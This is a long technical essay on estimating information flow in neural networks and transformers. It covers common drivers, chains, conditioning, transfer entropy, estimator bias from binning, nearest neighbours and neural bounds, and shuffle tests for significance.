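Two attention heads in the same layer can read the same residual stream. They run in parallel, so neither can affect the other, but their outputs become dependent if both pick up the same fact from the stream. A prompt template can create this dependence across a whole layer. Suppose an auditor takes half of the prompts from one template and half from another, and each of 100 heads in a layer is highly active on 90% of the prompts from the first template and 10% of those from the second. If nothing else links the heads, the template plays the role of S, and every pair of heads shares 0.32 bit of mutual information. A graph with an edge for each dependent pair would have 4,950 false edges.

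If a common driver reaches two parts after different delays, transfer entropy shows a false direction. Suppose the driver D is a fresh coin toss at every step. P copies D one step later and Q copies it two steps later, so Q always equals P's previous value. The transfer entropy is 1 bit from P to Q and 0 from Q to P, as if Q copied P. *A Graph Algorithmic Approach to Separate Direct from Indirect Neural Interactions* (Wollstadt, Meyer and Wibral, 2015) lists this as one of two main sources of false links when researchers analyse brain recordings pair by pair.

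The same thing can happen in a transformer when layer depth is treated as time. Suppose heads in layer 3 copy a fact about an early word to token position A, and heads in layer 4 copy it to position B. The residual stream at A then predicts the stream at B one layer later. In a GPT-style model, information moves only forward along the text, so an auditor can dismiss the link if B comes before A. If B comes after A, the architecture allows the link, and the auditor can't tell from the score that it is false.

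When a shared driver reaches two components after equal delays, a false signal is less likely only if the driver keeps changing. In *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy*, Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014) consider two components that copy the same fair bit after the same delay, and calculate that the last value of one gives 1 bit of information about the next value of the other. That figure is right only if the driver keeps its value from one step to the next. If the bit is tossed again at every step, the correct figure is 0.

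Many properties of a text, such as its language, persist from token to token. Suppose two heads each indicate the language at every token, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other. If the analyst conditions on only the target's latest value, the transfer entropy is about 0.09 bit in each direction, although neither head affects the other. Conditioning on a longer history of the target reduces this false score, because a run of the target's own values already identifies the language.

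### Chains

Wollstadt and colleagues describe chains as the other source of false links. In an experiment on a turtle's brain with the eyes still attached, researchers recorded the retina and the optic tectum, a visual area, during random pulses of light. Transfer entropy was significant from the light to the retina and from the retina to the tectum, but also from the light to the tectum, although light has no direct route there. The delay of the light-to-tectum link matched the sum of the other two delays to within 5%.

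The light does drive the tectum, by way of the retina, so the third link is an error only if the score is meant to map direct connections. Similarly, in a transformer, a head in layer 5 might transform what a head in layer 2 writes, and a head in layer 9 might use only the transformed version. An auditor should then count the layer-2 head as a driver of the layer-9 head, but not as one of its direct inputs.

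Wollstadt and colleagues' algorithm uses the delays to find doubtful links. It flags a link if another route between the same two points has about the same total delay. In a triangle with links from X to Y, Y to Z and X to Z, the link from X to Z may appear only because X affects Z through Y, or the link from Y to Z may appear only because X drives both. At most one of the two is false, but the algorithm flags both because its designers would rather miss real links than include false ones.

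This test can't be applied to the heads and MLPs of a transformer. Each sits in a fixed layer, so the delay between two of them is the difference between their layer numbers, and every route from layer 2 to layer 9 has a total delay of seven. The algorithm would therefore flag every link that had an alternative route.

Without time or layer order, joint probabilities can't distinguish a chain from a common driver. In one such chain, A is a fair bit, S is a copy of A with a 10% chance of error, and B is a copy of S with the same chance of error. The joint probabilities of A, S and B are the same as in the running example, where S feeds both A and B. In both cases, A and B share 0.32 bit of information, and none once S is known.

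### Shared effects and selected prompts

Conditioning can also create dependence, as with the note that records whether two coins match. Selecting prompts is a form of conditioning. Suppose a model refuses a request if at least one of two heads is active, and each head is active on half of the prompts, independently of the other. An auditor who studies only the refusals excludes the prompts where both heads are inactive. Among the remaining prompts, if one head is inactive, the other must be active, so the two heads have 0.25 bit of mutual information, although they have none across the full set of prompts. The same can happen when an auditor keeps only the prompts that a model answers correctly.

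The residual stream is another shared effect, because it adds the heads' outputs. If two heads each write an independent 0 or 1 into the same direction, and the auditor conditions on the sum, a sum of 1 means that exactly one head wrote a 1. That happens half the time, so the heads share 0.5 bit given the sum. Conditioning on the stream after both heads can therefore create a false link, although conditioning on the stream before them can remove one.

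### Conditioning on the driver

The standard remedy for a common driver is to condition on it. In the running example, I(B;Y|S) = 0, because once S is known, only the two separate flips remain uncertain. The true driver, A, keeps some of its signal. It determines Y completely, so I(A;Y|S) equals the uncertainty about Y that remains once S is known, which is H(0.1), or about 0.47 bit.

For processes in time, the corresponding measure is *conditional transfer entropy*:

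T(X→Y | Z) = I(Y's present ; X's past | Y's past, Z's past)

Z can be one process or many, and when it is many, researchers often call the measure *multivariate* transfer entropy. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) calls transfer entropy *complete* when Z includes all of the target's other direct inputs, and *apparent* when the analyst conditions on none of them. Complete transfer entropy can also reveal drivers that apparent transfer entropy misses. In the background pattern of the cellular automaton rule 18, the next value of every second cell depends jointly on its two neighbours, as in the XOR examples. For those cells, apparent transfer entropy from each neighbour was zero and complete transfer entropy was about 1 bit.

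*Causation entropy* measures how much a component's last value reduces uncertainty about the target's next value, given the last values of a set of components the analyst chooses. If the set contains only the target, causation entropy equals transfer entropy. In a simulated chain from Z to Y to X, *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) found positive transfer entropy from Z to X, but causation entropy close to zero when the set included Y.

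Sun and colleagues prove two guarantees for systems in which each step depends only on the previous one. If the conditioning set contains all of the target's direct causes, no other component gets a positive score. A direct cause outside the set always gets a positive score, provided that each cause has a detectable effect on the probabilities whatever else is known. Both guarantees assume that the analysis includes every component, so they don't cover unrecorded drivers.

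Since nobody knows the direct causes in advance, their algorithm starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the component with the highest score given those already in the set. It stops when no remaining component adds information, then removes any member that adds nothing beyond the others. On the running example, a version of this search without time steps picks A first, because A gives 1 bit about Y, while S gives 0.53 bit and B gives 0.32 bit. Neither S nor B adds information about Y once A is known, so the search correctly ends with A alone. If the auditor hasn't recorded A, the search ends with S, which does drive Y through A. If the auditor has recorded neither A nor S, it ends with B.

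Building the set one component at a time keeps the amount of computation manageable. Wollstadt and colleagues describe a full search over combinations as feasible only for systems of fewer than about 20 parts. In an XOR system, however, no single source scores above zero, so the one-at-a-time search stops before selecting anything. The condition in the second guarantee excludes such systems.

### Why conditioning fails in a deterministic network

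As the copies in the running example become more reliable, B's false score rises and conditioning on S removes more of A's true signal.

| Chance that a copy comes out flipped | B's false score, I(B;Y) | A's score once S is known, I(A;Y given S) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.32 bit | 0.47 bit |
| 1% | 0.86 bit | 0.08 bit |
| 0.1% | 0.98 bit | 0.01 bit |
| 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

A drives Y equally in every row, because setting A always sets Y. The rows differ in how often A departs from S, and only those departures show that Y follows A rather than following S directly. At a flip rate of 1%, an auditor with 1,000 recordings has about ten such cases. At a flip rate of zero there are none, and conditioning on S removes the true driver's signal along with the false one.

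The last row applies to a trained network. The prompt determines every activation, so conditioning on the full prompt leaves nothing to vary, and every score is exactly zero. Similarly, the residual stream at all the positions a head reads determines that head's output. If an analyst conditions on it, even components that supply everything the head uses would score zero for that head.

In causal inference terms, the *causal faithfulness assumption* fails. This is the assumption that every independence in the data, conditional or not, reflects a missing causal connection. *When causation does not imply correlation* (2015) summarises it as "no causation without correlation". The usual defence is that influence without dependence requires two effects to cancel exactly, which is very unlikely. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) puts this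 mathematically, stating that exact cancellation has probability zero if all the coefficients in a linear system come independently from continuous distributions.

The argument is weaker for a neural network because training adjusts all the weights together and can favour cancellation, as in the heads and neurons that seem to erase what earlier layers wrote. Faithfulness can also fail in other ways. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists XOR-type connections and deterministic relations. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates the deterministic case with a chain much like the chain of copies in the previous section.

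The failure matters in practice because many algorithms for discovering causal structure, including the well-known *PC algorithm*, delete a link whenever its two ends are independent given some other variables. With a flip rate of zero, S, A, B and Y are always equal, so any two of them are independent given a third. Every link would then qualify for deletion, and which links survived would depend on the order in which the algorithm ran its tests.

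*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post on circuit analysis, goes further and argues that no faithful causal graph over a network's activations exists, because each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below. It points to factored space models, an alternative causal framework that can handle deterministic relations. The claim is right for a graph that includes a component and everything that determines it. It is too strong for a graph of a few recorded components, because the unrecorded ones then act like the coin flips in the running example and can make the recorded ones distinguishable again. But those unrecorded components may also be common drivers. If the auditor records everything, true drivers can therefore score zero, but recording less can give false drivers a score above zero.

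Treating groups of neurons as single variables can partly help. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) points out that near-copies inside a group may break faithfulness within that group but leave it intact between groups. For example, an auditor who analyses whole heads can tolerate two nearly identical neurons in the same head. Grouping doesn't help when one whole group determines another.

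### How a driver stays hidden in a readable network

*Causal sufficiency* is the assumption that no unobserved variable drives two or more of the observed ones. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) calls violations of this assumption inevitable in real-world data, because nobody can observe everything. An auditor of a neural network can observe every activation, but an analysis rarely includes every number in the network. A *hidden common driver* is any common driver that the auditor did not record or left out of the analysis.

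Reducing each activation vector to its norm (its length), which leaves one number per token for each head or layer, can hide a driver. Suppose a component represents S by the direction of its output, using one vector for 0 and another for 1, both of length 1. The norm is then always 1 and contains no information about S. An auditor who conditions on the norm has nominally included the driver, but B still has its full 0.32 bit.

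Sampling can also leave a common driver unrecorded. If an auditor records 500 of 10,000 neurons at random, there is a 5% chance that a particular driver is among them. Token positions are also easy to omit. In the prompt "The capital of France is", two heads at the last position may both copy from the position of "France". An auditor who records only the last position sees the two heads vary together from country to country but doesn't see the activations that feed them both.

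Sparse autoencoders and other feature dictionaries leave a remainder, the part of an activation that the sum of learned features doesn't reproduce. Even when a dictionary accounts for 99% of the variance, the remainder can contain all the information about a variable. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 1 and represent the bit S as +0.1 or −0.1 along one direction that nothing else uses. S contributes only 0.01, or 1%, of the variance, so the dictionary could miss it entirely and leave the whole bit in the remainder.

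Conditioning on an inaccurate measurement of a driver also leaves part of the false signal in place. If the auditor conditions on a version of S that is wrong 10% of the time, B still shares about 0.09 bit with Y. This is far less than 0.32 bit, but in a large dataset it would be clearly above zero, and the auditor might take it as evidence that B matters.

### Testing some published rules

Mechanistic Validity is an online guide to testing claims about *circuits*, subsets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a behaviour. The guide's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* treats layer depth as time and gives rules for interpreting the scores. Under these rules, a high score in one direction and a low score in the other means genuine flow, while high scores in both directions mean a shared input or confounding (dependence from outside the pair). Zero transfer entropy with high mutual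 information means a common cause without direct transmission.

Each rule is right for some systems and wrong for others:

| System | Transfer entropy X→Y | Transfer entropy Y→X | The guide's reading | Actual wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh coin toss reaches X, then Y one step later | 1 bit | 0 | Genuine flow from X to Y | Common driver only |
| X and Y each produce a fresh bit and repeat the other's last one | 1 bit | 1 bit | Shared input | Each drives the other |
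| A fresh coin toss reaches X and Y at the same step | 0 | 0 | Common cause | Common driver only |
| X and Y copy each other without error from the same random start | 0 | 0 | Common cause | Each drives the other |

No rule based only on statistics of X and Y can fix the second row, because three different systems produce records with the same probabilities. In the first, X and Y have no effect on each other, but both receive two outside streams of coin tosses, A and B. X receives A after one step and B after two, while Y receives B after one step and A after two. In the second, X and Y each repeat the other's bits. In the third, Y repeats X's bits, but the apparent link from Y to X comes from an outside stream.

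The architecture makes the rule for two-way scores more useful because later positions can't influence earlier ones. On a fixed text, a genuine positive score from a later position to an earlier one therefore shows that something outside the pair contributes to it, though the forward link may still be real. Transfer entropy can't tell which of two heads informs the other when both read the same stream position, although the guide suggests it can. A head has no value at an earlier layer, so the measure reduces to ordinary mutual information, which doesn't indicate direction.

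The guide's other pages are more cautious. Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* warns that common inputs from the residual stream can confound the results, and says a shared upstream cause is the likely, but not certain, explanation for two-way links. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* recommends using the scores to pick candidate links and then testing them by intervention. If a link scores high but intervening on it has no effect, the page interprets the score as confounding. That interpretation is sound as long as the intervention is a fair test.

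The A07 page also defines transfer entropy differently, by conditioning on all the other components that could influence the target. In a transformer, these include the components that supply X's input. Together they determine X, so X adds no information beyond theirs, and its exact score is zero whether or not it drives the target. Any positive score must come from something the calculation left out or from estimation error. It is also unclear whether the guide's accompanying script tracks perturbations, as the C03 page describes, or uses natural variation, as the C07 page describes.

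### Inequalities for hidden drivers

Some patterns of dependence are too strong for certain hidden drivers to explain. Chaves, Luft and colleagues (2014), in *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities*, begin with three observed variables that don't affect one another. If hidden drivers are independent of each other and each feeds at most two of the variables, then

I(V₁;V₂) + I(V₁;V₃) ≤ H(V₁)

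If independent drivers each feed only two of the three variables, the information V₁ shares with V₂ plus the information it shares with V₃ cannot exceed V₁'s own uncertainty. For example, if the driver shared with V₂ completely determines V₁, then V₁ cannot depend on the driver it shares with V₃. Three identical copies of a fair bit violate this inequality because V₁ has one bit of uncertainty but shares one bit with each of the other two, so at least one driver must feed all three.

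For larger groups, if each hidden driver feeds at most m variables, the mutual information between any one variable and each of the others sums to at most (m − 1) times that variable's entropy. Each of the 100 heads whose activity depends on the template has an entropy of 1 bit and shares 0.32 bit with each of the other 99, for a total of 31.7 bits. Some hidden driver must therefore feed at least 33 heads. The true number is 100, so the bound is loose, but it shows that something affects a large part of the layer at once. The bound assumes that the variables don't affect one another, which holds here because heads in the same layer can't.

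The method can also give a lower limit on direct influence. If V₁ may affect V₂ directly, but each hidden driver still feeds only two of the three variables, the strength of the arrow from V₁ to V₂, in the sense of Janzing and colleagues, is at least

I(V₁;V₂) + I(V₁;V₃) − H(V₁)

In the running example, take A as V₁, Y as V₂ and B as V₃. The lower limit is 1 + 0.32 − 1, or 0.32 bit, which is correct because the arrow from A to Y has a strength of 1 bit. With A and B swapped, the formula gives 0.32 + 0.32 − 1, which is negative and therefore gives no information about B's influence on Y.

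At a flip rate of 1%, however, the same calculation gives B an influence of at least 0.72 bit. This result is wrong because using B as V₁ assumes there is no arrow from A to Y, when there is one. Auditing a transformer requires further care because a prompt can easily feed all three variables. A single driver common to all three is compatible with any probabilities, so they then set no lower limit on the influence.

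Chaves and colleagues also point out that a violation of their inequalities rules out the assumed structure, but satisfying them doesn't confirm it. Passive observation also can't always distinguish a common cause from direct influence unless the analyst has an independent limit on how strong the direct influence could be.

### Replacing natural variation with noise

An experimenter can remove common drivers altogether by setting the components at random. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, apply this idea to neural networks with a measure called *effective information*. They force every neuron in a layer to take random values, independently of the others and with all values equally likely, and calculate the mutual information between that layer and the next:

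EI = I(L₁;L₂) with L₁ set to independent, uniform noise

Any information that reaches the second layer must come from the noise. In the running example, setting A and B to independent fair bits gives 1 bit of information between A and Y and 0 bits between B and Y. The result is the same at every flip rate, including zero, so determinism is no longer an obstacle.

A large weight also need not mean a large influence, as measured by effective information. For a single connection into a sigmoid neuron, whose output always lies between 0 and 1, effective information is highest at a weight of about 2.7. With larger weights, most inputs give an output close to 0 or 1, where changing the input hardly changes the output.

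Connections can also overlap, which makes it harder to tell from the next layer which neuron the noise came from. Mattsson and colleagues add up the information that each connection would transmit by itself and call the total *sensitivity*. They then subtract the effective information of the whole layer to get *degeneracy*, the amount lost to overlap. In their small networks, effective information changed most when the training error fell fastest.

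Independent noise also produces combinations of activations that no prompt would produce. Grant and colleagues found the same problem with other interventions. Effective information therefore measures what a layer can transmit, which may be very different from what it transmits on real prompts.

The calculation is also practical only for very small layers. Mattsson and colleagues shrank images of handwritten digits to 5 by 5 pixels and kept only five of the ten digits so they could use hidden layers of six neurons. Even when they divided each neuron's range into just eight bins, the full measure needed about ten million noise samples to settle in layers of up to six neurons. Adding up the information for separate pairs of neurons is easier, but it misses joint effects such as XOR, and with 256 bins it could still take millions of samples.

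## Estimating information flow from recorded activations

The examples so far used systems with known probabilities. An auditor of a trained network has only a finite set of recordings and must estimate the information from them. The estimate can be badly wrong even when the auditor has chosen the right quantity. With real-valued activations, the quantity may not have a useful value to estimate.

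### Infinite information in a deterministic layer

Suppose a neuron computes tanh(X), where X is a real number and tanh is an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. The exact output determines X to any number of decimal places, so the mutual information between X and the output is infinite. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the same holds for whole layers of a deterministic network with continuous inputs and activation functions like tanh.

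If the inputs come from a finite dataset, almost any choice of weights gives every input a different activation. The information then equals the entropy of the dataset, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs. This is true of every layer, before and after training, however few neurons it has, because even a single real number can take a different value for each input, if only in its later decimal places.

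This fact became central to a dispute about how networks learn. In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported that training has two phases: hidden layers first gain information about both the input and the correct output (fitting), then lose information about the input (compression). According to their *information bottleneck* account, compression is why networks perform well on new data. Their evidence came from a small tanh network with 12 inputs and layers of 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons. To get finite values, they divided each neuron's range into 30 equal bins and calculated the information from the binned activations.

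Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the original code and got the same two phases. But when they replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs 0 for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, the compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers. They explain the difference using a single neuron as an example. As its weight grows during training, most tanh outputs move close to −1 or 1 and fall into the two end bins, leaving about 1 bit of information. Positive ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so they spread over more bins.

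They also kept the tanh network and changed only the bins. When they placed the bin edges closer together near −1 and 1, most layers no longer showed compression. When they binned at the full precision of the computer, the information stayed at 12 bits in most layers for nearly all of training.

Goldfeld and colleagues instead made the information finite by adding random noise to every hidden neuron as part of the network itself. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the number of errors (51 on average, against 50 without noise), but a standard deviation of 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. In a noisy version of the small tanh network, the information did fall late in training, because activations for inputs of the same class had moved close together and the noise made them hard to tell apart. The earlier binned curves had been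 measuring this clustering. Constraining the weights prevented tight clusters and also removed the compression. The constrained network did better on new data, which is evidence against the claimed benefit of compression.

Even the published summaries of this work disagree. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), which presents the original side of the dispute, lists Goldfeld and colleagues among those who observed compression with ReLU. Their paper reports compression in a two-neuron network with a variant of ReLU, but almost none with ReLU in the original architecture.

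Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, calculated the information exactly instead of estimating it, by training networks whose activations can take only a limited set of values. All layers showed fitting and the output layer always showed compression, but compression in the hidden layers depended on the activation function. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby therefore found a real effect in some networks but were wrong to treat it as general.

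### What binning and added noise do to a score

An auditor who bins activations, or adds noise only for the analysis, faces these problems, including a score that depends on the scale of the activations. If a hidden neuron computes wX, where X is standard normal, and the auditor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy activation carries ½ log₂(1 + w²/0.01) bits of information about X, or about 3.3 bits when w is 1. Dividing w by 10 and multiplying the next layer's weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the information falls to 0.5 bit. Comparing components whose activations differ in scale can therefore give a ranking unrelated to the network's behaviour.

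Saxe and colleagues point out that estimated information can also rise from one layer to the next, even though a later layer in a plain feedforward network can't contain more information about the input than the layer that feeds it. This happens because the noise or binning used in the analysis isn't passed on to the next layer. If the weights amplify a signal that was too faint to detect in layer 3, the analysis can detect it in layer 4, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the signal had bypassed layer 3.

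Tracing a discrete message, such as a yes-or-no label, avoids infinite values, because the information can't exceed the entropy of the message. But if every input in the dataset produces a different activation, the exact activation identifies the input and therefore the label, so every layer carries the whole label in principle. In Goldfeld and colleagues' digit network, even two bins per neuron were enough to distinguish nearly all of 10,000 images in every layer. A useful score has to measure the information available at a stated resolution or to a stated kind of classifier.

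### Bins and nearest neighbours

The simplest estimator of the mutual information between two components divides each one's range into bins, counts how many recordings fall into each combination of bins, and treats the frequencies as probabilities. Coarse bins hide dependence, while fine bins create it. With a bins for one component, b for the other, and N recordings, two independent components score on average about

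(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

as long as each combination of bins holds several recordings. With 10 equally full bins each and 1,000 recordings, this is about 0.06 bit. With 30 bins each, most combinations hold one recording or none, and independent components score about 0.7 bit, more than twice the false lead B's 0.32 bit in the running example.

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, use distances between recordings instead of fixed bins. Each recording i is a pair of activations (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the method has four steps:

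1. Find the recording's k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two pairs is the larger of their difference in x and their difference in y.
2. Count the recordings that are closer than this distance in x alone, and call the number nₓ.
3. Do the same in y alone to get n_y.
4. Average over all recordings and calculate I = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ⟨ψ(nₓ + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)⟩.

The angle brackets mean the average, and ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. The result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If x and y are unrelated, many recordings are close in x but far apart in y, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If they are strongly related, recordings that are close in x are usually close in y too, so the counts are small and the estimate is higher. With 1,000 recordings and k = 3, if every count were 30, the estimate would be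 about 1.4 bits.

The method uses small distances where the data are dense and larger ones where they are sparse. Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error for independent variables in any case they tested, although they had no proof that this always holds. The method is still used for networks. For example, *Transfer entropy and O-information to detect grokking in tensor network multi-class classification* (2025) uses it to calculate conditional mutual information.

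Repeated values can distort nearest-neighbour estimates, however. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions in giant molecular clouds* (2024), an astrophysics paper, warns that duplicates make a nearest-neighbour distance zero, which makes the entropy estimate infinitely negative, and that they can also bias Kraskov's estimate of mutual information. Duplicates are common in network recordings because ReLU neurons and sparse autoencoder features output exactly 0 on many inputs. When Saxe and colleagues used nearest neighbours to estimate a layer's entropy, they added 10⁻¹⁶ to every distance to keep the estimate finite. A recording whose distance is zero then contributes about −53 bits per neuron to the average, and this value depends only on the added constant.

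The number of recordings needed also grows quickly with the number of dimensions. For their noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues cite a proof that any good estimator of a layer's entropy needs a sample that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. In the small tanh network, whose widest hidden layer has 10 neurons, guaranteeing an error of about 0.8 nat would take 4 billion samples under their theory. They used 4 million, after checking that adding more didn't change the results. A single attention head commonly outputs 64 or 128 numbers, so auditors often reduce each head's output to one number, such as its norm, before estimating information flow.

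### Neural lower bounds

Another approach trains a second neural network to distinguish real pairs of activations from mismatched ones. For any bounded function f of a pair,

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over real pairs) − ln(average of e^f over mismatched pairs)

in nats, where a mismatched pair combines X from one input with Y from another. The best choice of f makes the two sides equal. Belghazi and colleagues' *MINE* (Mutual Information Neural Estimator) trains a network to find an f that makes the right-hand side as large as possible.

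The inequality holds for the true averages, but an auditor has only sample averages. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show how these can mislead. Suppose f equals F on all N real pairs in the sample and 0 on all N mismatched ones. The formula then gives F, which the network can make arbitrarily large. But mismatched pairs on which f equals F could occur with probability 1/N and still have at least a one-in-four chance of not appearing in the sample. The true second term would then be at least F − ln N, so the true bound would be at most ln N. An estimator that allows for unseen events therefore can't give a value above about ln N.

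McAllester and Stratos's main theorem applies to any estimator that uses only samples and gives a lower bound on mutual information with 99% confidence for every distribution. With N samples, where N is at least 50, that lower bound will almost always be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. For a million recordings, this limit is about 47 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 10¹⁴ recordings. They also identify an error in the proof that MINE needs far fewer samples than this.

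The ceiling rules out guaranteed estimates of how much information two wide layers share, which may be hundreds of bits. It doesn't prevent such estimates for a yes-or-no message, which carries at most 1 bit. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating large values as the difference between two entropies. This worked better than lower bounds in their tests, but the estimate isn't guaranteed to be either a lower or an upper bound.

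Neural estimators of transfer entropy build on the same idea. In *Which bits went where?*, Murphy, Yin and Bassett (2024) estimate how well a target's past predicts its future, then how well the target's and source's pasts together predict that future, and subtract the first estimate from the second. Each estimate uses InfoNCE, a lower bound on mutual information based on picking the true future out of a batch of candidates. InfoNCE can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 9 bits for a batch of 512.

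They tested the method on a version of the XOR system in which two random processes determine a third, and a fourth stores the third's previous value. The method located the 1 bit of transfer entropy that the two random processes provide jointly, which pairwise scores would miss. But it assigned the arriving bit to the third process in half the training runs and to the fourth in the other half, because the two carry the same information one step apart. An auditor who ran it once might think only one of them received the signal.

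A transformer can replace the simpler networks in such an estimator and read a longer history. That may bring the estimate closer to the best available bound, but the limit set by the sample size still applies, because McAllester and Stratos's theorem holds however the bound is computed.

### Newer estimates for large hidden states

In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) convert each hidden state into a list of 0s and 1s four times as long as the original vector. They train the converter for accurate reconstruction, with penalties on the bits' entropy and pairwise correlations, then estimate the hidden states' entropy by adding up the entropies of the separate bits. They tested this on vectors made by adding a random selection of r fixed directions, so that the true entropy was r bits, and their estimates closely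 followed r. Without the penalties, the estimates were clearly too high.

They then recorded activations from Llama 3.2-1B, a small language model, on 262,144 sentences. The estimated entropy of a layer rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which happened at a later token in deeper layers. These estimates are better for comparing layers than for measuring a layer's entropy in absolute terms. The summed entropy can be too high because bits with low pairwise correlation can still be dependent (the three bits in an XOR are uncorrelated in pairs). The formula printed in the paper also omits the term for a bit being 0, which would make a fair bit count as half a bit. The synthetic vectors were exact sums of independent parts, which real hidden states probably aren't.

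*Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) introduces a faster entropy estimator for vectors and applies it to models with 1 million to 12 billion parameters. The estimator is useful for tracking a model over training, but entropy alone doesn't show what the information is about or which components share it.

### From classifier accuracy to a lower bound

For a specific message M, training a probe on the recorded activations X is usually more practical. Venkatesh and colleagues estimate M-information flow this way. They measure the probe's accuracy on inputs it wasn't trained on and convert it to bits using *Fano's inequality*.

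Suppose the message is a balanced yes-or-no label and the classifier is right 90% of the time. Once we know the classifier's guess, the only thing left to learn about the label is whether the guess is wrong. That question has an entropy of at most H(0.1), or about 0.47 bit. The label started with 1 bit of uncertainty, so

I(M;X) ≥ 1 − H(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bit

For a message with more than two values, a wrong guess still leaves several possibilities. The general inequality is

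I(M;X) ≥ H(M) − H(e) − e log₂(m − 1)

where e is the error rate and m is the number of values. With ten equally likely values, 90% accuracy gives at least 2.5 bits.

The bound depends on how balanced the label is. If the answer is "yes" for 90% of inputs, a classifier that always answers "yes" is also 90% accurate, but H(M) is then only 0.47 bit and the bound is correctly zero. The test accuracy is also an estimate. A measured 90% on 1,000 new inputs is compatible with a true accuracy of 88%, which would lower the bound for a balanced label to 0.47 bit.

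The true information may be much higher than the bound. Suppose a component reveals a balanced binary label perfectly on 80% of inputs and carries no information about it on the rest. The best classifier is right 90% of the time, so Fano's inequality gives a bound of 0.53 bit, but the component carries 0.8 bit. If the classifier outputs probabilities, H(M) minus its average log loss (−log₂ of the probability it gave the correct answer) is also a lower bound, which here would be the full 0.8 bit for the best such classifier.

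### Why subtracting two lower bounds fails

M-information flow requires conditional information, which Venkatesh and colleagues obtain by subtraction:

I(M;X₁|X₂) = I(M;X₁,X₂) − I(M;X₂)

The equation is exact, but the classifiers give only a lower bound on each term on the right. If the bound on the second term is too low, the subtraction removes too little and the result is too high.

For example, suppose X₂ consists of two bits whose XOR is the message, and X₁ is a copy of the message that is wrong 10% of the time. X₂ determines the message, so the true conditional information in X₁ given X₂ is zero. A linear classifier can't compute XOR. Limited to what it can learn from each bit separately, it would score 50% on X₂, giving a bound of 0 bits. With X₁ added, it would score 90%, giving 0.53 bit. The estimated conditional information would therefore be 0.53 bit instead of zero.

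The estimate can also be too low. Let X₂ be the noisy copy and X₁ the pair of bits. The same classifier is right 90% of the time with or without X₁, so the estimate is zero, although the true value is 0.47 bit. A guaranteed lower bound would need a lower bound for the first term and an upper bound for the second. Murphy and colleagues' transfer entropy is also a difference of two lower bounds, so it has the same weakness.

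Overestimates are especially likely for M-information flow because it is a maximum over many subsets, and the largest estimate may well come from the subset with the largest error.

### Testing a score against chance

An auditor can find out how large a score chance alone would produce by breaking the link between two components. For mutual information, the usual test is to shuffle one component's recordings across inputs and recalculate the score, perhaps 999 times. If 4 of the shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The shuffled scores contain the same binning errors as the real one, so the test allows for them.

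Shuffling individual tokens is a mistake when activations persist through a text. Suppose an auditor records 100 tokens from each of 10 prompts. One component indicates whether the prompt is formal and another whether it is about sport, and the two properties are set by independent coin tosses. The auditor has 1,000 recordings of each component but only 10 independent observations, so chance matches between the properties give an average score of about 0.09 bit. Shuffling individual tokens destroys the persistence and gives an average of about 0.0007 bit, which makes the unshuffled score look highly significant.

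The shuffle therefore has to keep each component's own sequence intact. For transfer entropy, the auditor can keep the target's record and replace the source's whole record with the same source's record from another prompt. This preserves the memory in both sequences. It also keeps activations at the same position in the text, which matters if they change systematically from the start of a prompt to the end. With one long recording, shifting the source by a large random number of steps also preserves its memory, but can break any shared pattern tied to position.

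Testing many pairs also produces false links. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs, so about 25,000 of them would pass a threshold of p < 0.05 even if all the heads were independent. Transfer entropy has a direction, which doubles the number of tests. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 10⁻⁷ for 499,500 tests. A shuffle test needs about ten million shuffles per pair to produce a p-value that small.

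A method that takes less computation shuffles every head's recordings separately, calculates all 499,500 scores, and keeps only the highest. After 999 repetitions, a real score that exceeds 95% of these maxima is unlikely to be due to chance, even though so many scores were tested. An auditor who can tolerate some false links can instead use the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which aims to limit the expected proportion of false links among those reported. It ranks the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. That link and all links with lower p-values pass. If 10,000 links pass, the p-value threshold is about 0.001, which requires only a few thousand shuffles.

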